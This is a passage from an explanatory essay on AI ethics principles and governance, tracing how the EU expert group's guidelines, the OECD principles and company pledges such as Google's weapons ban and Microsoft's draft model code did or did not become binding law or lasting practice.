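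| Ethics lobbying | Using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation | Offering self-regulation as a substitute for law |
| Ethics dumping | Doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and importing the results | Training facial recognition where privacy law is weak, then using it in the EU |
| Ethics shirking | Doing less ethical work where it seems to bring a lower return | Giving gig workers weaker protection |

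Shopping depends on having many sets of principles to choose from, whereas dumping and shirking would be possible even if nobody had published any. Floridi hoped that the guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group would provide a common standard that made shopping easier to spot.

Floridi belonged to that group, as did the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who came to regard its work as ethics washing. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando were to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out completely. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final version contains neither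 that term nor "non-negotiable", and refers to "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, and trade associations brought industry's share to half. Only four members were ethics experts. In slides for a European Parliament panel shortly before publication, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the red lines disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

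The public account of these negotiations therefore comes mostly from people who lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but the two had worked together on drafts. Still, anyone can check the final wording, and industry had an obvious interest in the change. Industry did not have a majority, so other members must at least have tolerated the result. Metzinger himself called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject, in an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

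The group's timetable is better evidence that ethics displaced law. Its members also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but they suspended that discussion in November 2018 because they feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. Work on ethics therefore delayed work on law, although the tight deadline explains this as well as deliberate obstruction by industry would. The EU later passed the AI Act, but nobody can tell how much sooner, or in what form, it would have done so without the guidelines.

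Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, combines most of these complaints and concludes that the principles are useless. Munn calls them meaningless because they are contested or incoherent and so hard to apply, isolated because the industry and its education system largely ignore ethics, and toothless because they lack consequences and suit corporate agendas. But drafters can correct vagueness, and some already had. According to Klöver and Fanta, the Commission's guidelines ask for an assessment of how a system would affect fundamental rights before anyone develops it. That is a specific task, and a later law can make it compulsory.

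*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) warns against "ethics bashing", the opposite mistake to ethics washing. Ethics bashers dismiss ethics and moral philosophy altogether by equating them with corporate ethics boards and self-regulation. A company's misuse of an argument does not make the argument bad, and legislators still need reasons for banning one use of AI and permitting another. The red lines that Metzinger wanted to keep came from an ethics working group.

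## Which principles became law or practice, and which were dropped?

The European Union's AI Act turned several principles, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, into legal duties for the makers of high-risk systems. Environmental protection stayed mostly voluntary. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons after less than seven years. Companies now have review teams and hundreds of tools for trustworthy AI, but there is little public evidence of how often these stop or change a product.

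To tell a rule from a declaration, it helps to ask whom the text binds, what exactly it requires or forbids, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Typical first-wave documents listed broad values but provided for no inspector or penalty.

### The OECD principles

The OECD's 2019 recommendation sets out five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI, along with five recommendations for governments. The principles cover well-being and sustainable development, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Governments that sign up make a political commitment that is not legally binding. The OECD reports on their progress, but a country that ignores the text risks only embarrassment. The G20 adopted the principles in June 2019, which gave them wider political support but no means of enforcement.

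The OECD revised the recommendation in May 2024. It now asks for ways to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that threaten undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The revision also covers misinformation and gives more weight to environmental sustainability. The OECD's requests are more specific than in 2019 but no more binding.

The OECD's clearest influence on the law is the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which determines what software the Act covers. The European Commission's 2021 draft defined AI partly by listing programming techniques. The final Act instead follows the definition that the OECD updated in November 2023. Both describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the Act's preamble says that the definition should match the work of international organisations.

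The principles themselves are harder to trace. The AI Act requires transparency and robustness. The OECD's principles had called for both five years earlier, but so had many other documents, and European laws on data protection and product safety already contained similar ideas. The order of events doesn't show which of these sources the legislators used.

### From seven requirements to the AI Act

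The link to law is easier to show for the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Recital 27 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) repeats all seven and calls them non-binding principles. A recital explains a law's purpose and can guide a court, but it creates no duties. The Act's duties are in its articles, which treat the seven requirements very unevenly.

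| Requirement in 2019 | Closest provisions of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training data; privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13: instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems; Article 50: disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content |
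| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data; Article 27: some users, mainly public services, assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct; makers of many general-purpose models must also document energy use |
| Accountability | Articles 12 and 17: automatic logs and a quality management system |

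Human oversight is one principle that changed between the guidelines and the law. The guidelines described three arrangements, in which a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and how to use it. The expert group did not prescribe any of these, and said that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It suggested that systems with less oversight need more testing and stricter governance. A checklist at the end included questions about whether developers had provided a stop button and guarded against excessive reliance on the system.

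Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control.

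The shared concern with stop buttons and excessive trust, together with the recital, is good evidence that the guidelines influenced Article 14. The law is far more demanding on paper but covers far fewer systems. The expert group's guidelines addressed AI in general, whereas Article 14 imposes no duty on a music recommendation service, for example. The article also does not specify how much time a human reviewer needs. An employer could appoint a trained person with the power to overrule a hiring program but give them only 30 seconds per applicant, and regulators would have to decide whether that was effective oversight.

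National authorities supervise high-risk systems, although most providers assess their own compliance before selling them. Companies that break the rules on these systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Some of the "red lines" that the expert group deleted from its guidelines reappeared in the Act. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The red line on autonomous weapons did not return, because the Act excludes military uses. The working group's list may not have been the source of these provisions, since campaigners and members of the European Parliament were demanding similar bans.

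The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Since 2 August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

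Article 14 was originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Parliament and the Council later reached a provisional deal on a delay, which had to be formally adopted before 2 August 2026 to stop the original date from taking effect. With the delay in force, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in December 2026, more than seven years after the guidelines appeared.

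### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 principles came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. Google decided not to renew the contract and published seven objectives for its AI, along with a list of four kinds it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. It still intended to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

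The pledge had some visible effect. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would be consistent with its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles were not the only reason.

In February 2025 the company removed the whole list. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, explained the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". They also pointed to the frameworks that governments and international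 bodies had published since 2018.

In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it will proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google has thus replaced its ban on building weapons with its own judgement of the risks and benefits.

Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company's decision erased the work of many people in the field and meant that Google would probably work on technology that can kill. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

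Google's argument has some merit, since a government may have good reasons to want capable companies involved in its defence, and a pledge made in 2018 need not bind a company forever. But the published frameworks are a poor substitute for this promise, because the OECD principles contain no ban on weapons and the AI Act excludes military uses. Google had made a clear commitment that outsiders could check, much like the pledge on autonomous weapons that Whittlestone and colleagues recommended as a model. It did not last because Google could delete it without anyone else's consent.

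### What happens inside companies

Google's reversal is easy to document because the company changed a public text. Ethical review can also lose influence while the text stays the same. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this "ethics suppression". It concerns a company's internal decisions, whereas ethics washing concerns its public image. For example, a company might set up a review team in good faith and later, under pressure from competitors, leave it with too little time or authority to change anything.

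Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. A single researcher coded the material on five points: what ethics structures each company had, whether they could affect decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could get concerns acted on, and whether ethical oversight kept its influence. The study reports a pattern only where several independent sources supported it.

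Frimpong found that the ethics structures at all four companies had less authority than their prominence suggested. Google divided oversight among engineering, policy, legal, product and research units, which made disputes harder to resolve. At OpenAI, prominent safety researchers left, and a leadership crisis in 2023 exposed disagreements about governance and speed. Meta often responded to problems after deployment instead of intervening during development. Microsoft had well-established review procedures and less visible conflict, but faced similar pressure to add AI to its products quickly.

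The mechanism is plausible, but the study can't show that competition caused the loss of influence. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had documented controversies, and included no company with a less controversial record for comparison. Some of the evidence also dates from well before ChatGPT set off the race to release generative AI. Google dismissed the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell two months later. Microsoft is a weak case for the theory because facing pressure doesn't mean it gave in. Google's deletion of its list is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that these companies did not publicly abandon ethics.

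Frimpong acknowledges that public documents rarely record what happened in a review meeting. Better evidence would be data on how often reviewers asked to delay or change a product, and how often managers agreed.

The tools that companies can use are easier to study. Papademas and colleagues counted the tools in the OECD's catalogue and examined who its trust marks were meant for. Most were for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and few were for regulators or other public bodies. Many required programming or data management skills. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies mainly use the marks to police themselves, and recommend tying the marks to legal or contractual requirements and independent audits.

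The principles required by law are not always the ones with the most tools. Digital security has few tools, even though Article 15 requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because Papademas and colleagues relied on the OECD's own labels, and developers may find security software outside a catalogue of trustworthy AI. Transparency has the most tools, perhaps because documenting a system is easier than making its decisions understandable.

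### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's earlier principles would fit into a short paragraph, but *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company's new draft code is 37 pages long. Microsoft released the draft for public consultation on 14 September 2026, and it covers only the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*).

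The greater change is that the code describes how the models themselves should behave, whereas the earlier principles set out values for people to respect when building AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It was Microsoft's first document of this kind, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar ones for their own models.

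Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations or trying to evade human oversight, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft says the code's overriding objective is that humans retain meaningful control over AI.

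The earlier documents rarely included a rule for what to do when two principles conflict, and putting one objective above the rest helps to fill that gap. Outsiders can also test the prohibitions by giving a released model a task that it can complete only by breaking one of them.

Woollacott reports that Microsoft is not yet using the draft code to train models and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027. Even then, Microsoft will be able to change the text whenever it likes, and training a model on a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The code also does not cover other companies' models, which some Microsoft products run on.

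### The White House Accord

The United States has relied more on voluntary frameworks than the EU or China. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) compares policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and describes the American approach as market-driven. In the Chinese documents, binding legislation made up 37.9% of the references to regulatory approaches. That percentage measures emphasis in the documents, not how many laws exist or how well they are enforced.

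The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 continues the American pattern, since it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. President Donald Trump and six AI companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The phrase "morally binding" in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) means much the same as not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to "police yourselves".

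Even so, the Accord goes further than most company principles of 2018 because it calls for outside checks. In the documents that Jobin and colleagues compared, most such calls came from groups other than companies. According to Kanchwala, the companies that signed the Accord have now committed to independent audits. It is easier to verify that an audit took place than that a company was accountable.

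It is less clear what the auditors will check. Without a common standard, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but can hardly judge whether those procedures are good enough. If companies choose their own auditors, the auditors will also have a reason to avoid upsetting them. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the law sets independence requirements for financial auditors.

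Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could supervise the Accord from outside, but it would have little effect without the power to demand information or impose penalties. The Accord itself imposes no legal penalty on a company that skips its audits, though American consumer protection law can sometimes punish a broken public promise as deception. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation.
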